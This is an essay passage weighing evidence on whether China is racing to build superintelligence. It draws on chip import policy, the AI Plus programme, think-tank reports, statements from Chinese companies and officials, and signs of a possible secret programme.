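In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: the United States has to slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. He adds that people in the AI industry who defend American strategy this way often begin by saying they are not experts on China.

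Rendall and colleagues doubted in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. China's chip policy is further evidence against such a race. When Washington relaxed limits on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government determined to reach superintelligence within a few years would have wanted to buy as many as it could. The restriction does not rule out a longer race, since a country that expects one has good reason to make its own chips.

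Chinese policy also puts much of its effort into using AI. The AI Plus programme promotes it in factories, schools and hospitals, and the latest five-year plan favours robots and other machines that run on it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts these long-term goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who care most about spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, doubts that the investment will pay off, noting that local governments are short of cash and many AI companies struggle to make a profit.

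The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the strongest opposing case, arguing that China can want both AGI and wide adoption. The state builds computing centres and pays for research, and companies such as Alibaba are supposed to produce the breakthroughs. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a speech that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But his speech is weak evidence of what the government wants, and the computing centres would be just as useful for running factories.

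Views inside Chinese companies may be changing. jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea", and has the impression that these companies are beginning to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they lack Aschenbrenner's main reason for a sprint, which is that the winner would dominate everyone else. They may also take fewer precautions.

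In September 2026 the Chinese government dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", and Thorbecke writes that it saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Soviet officials had viewed the Baruch Plan similarly. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. In November 2026, when Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on guardrails, his treasury secretary said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

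On the evidence so far, Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the Chinese government, whatever some Chinese companies hope to build. But China may not be far behind, and its government could still start a sprint. Brookings expects Chinese companies to remain short of computing power for the foreseeable future. That would limit a sprint even if Beijing ordered one, unless the companies found ways to use much less computing power or stole a finished American model.

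A decline in China's openness about AI could be an early sign of a secret programme. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, says that Xi again promoted open source and described AI as a public good. The heads of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to stop releasing their models, but other reports suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. If Chinese models began to disappear from public view, American analysts would have to interpret the silence, as Georgy Flerov did in 1942. It might mean that a secret programme had begun, or only that Beijing wanted to keep valuable products at home.
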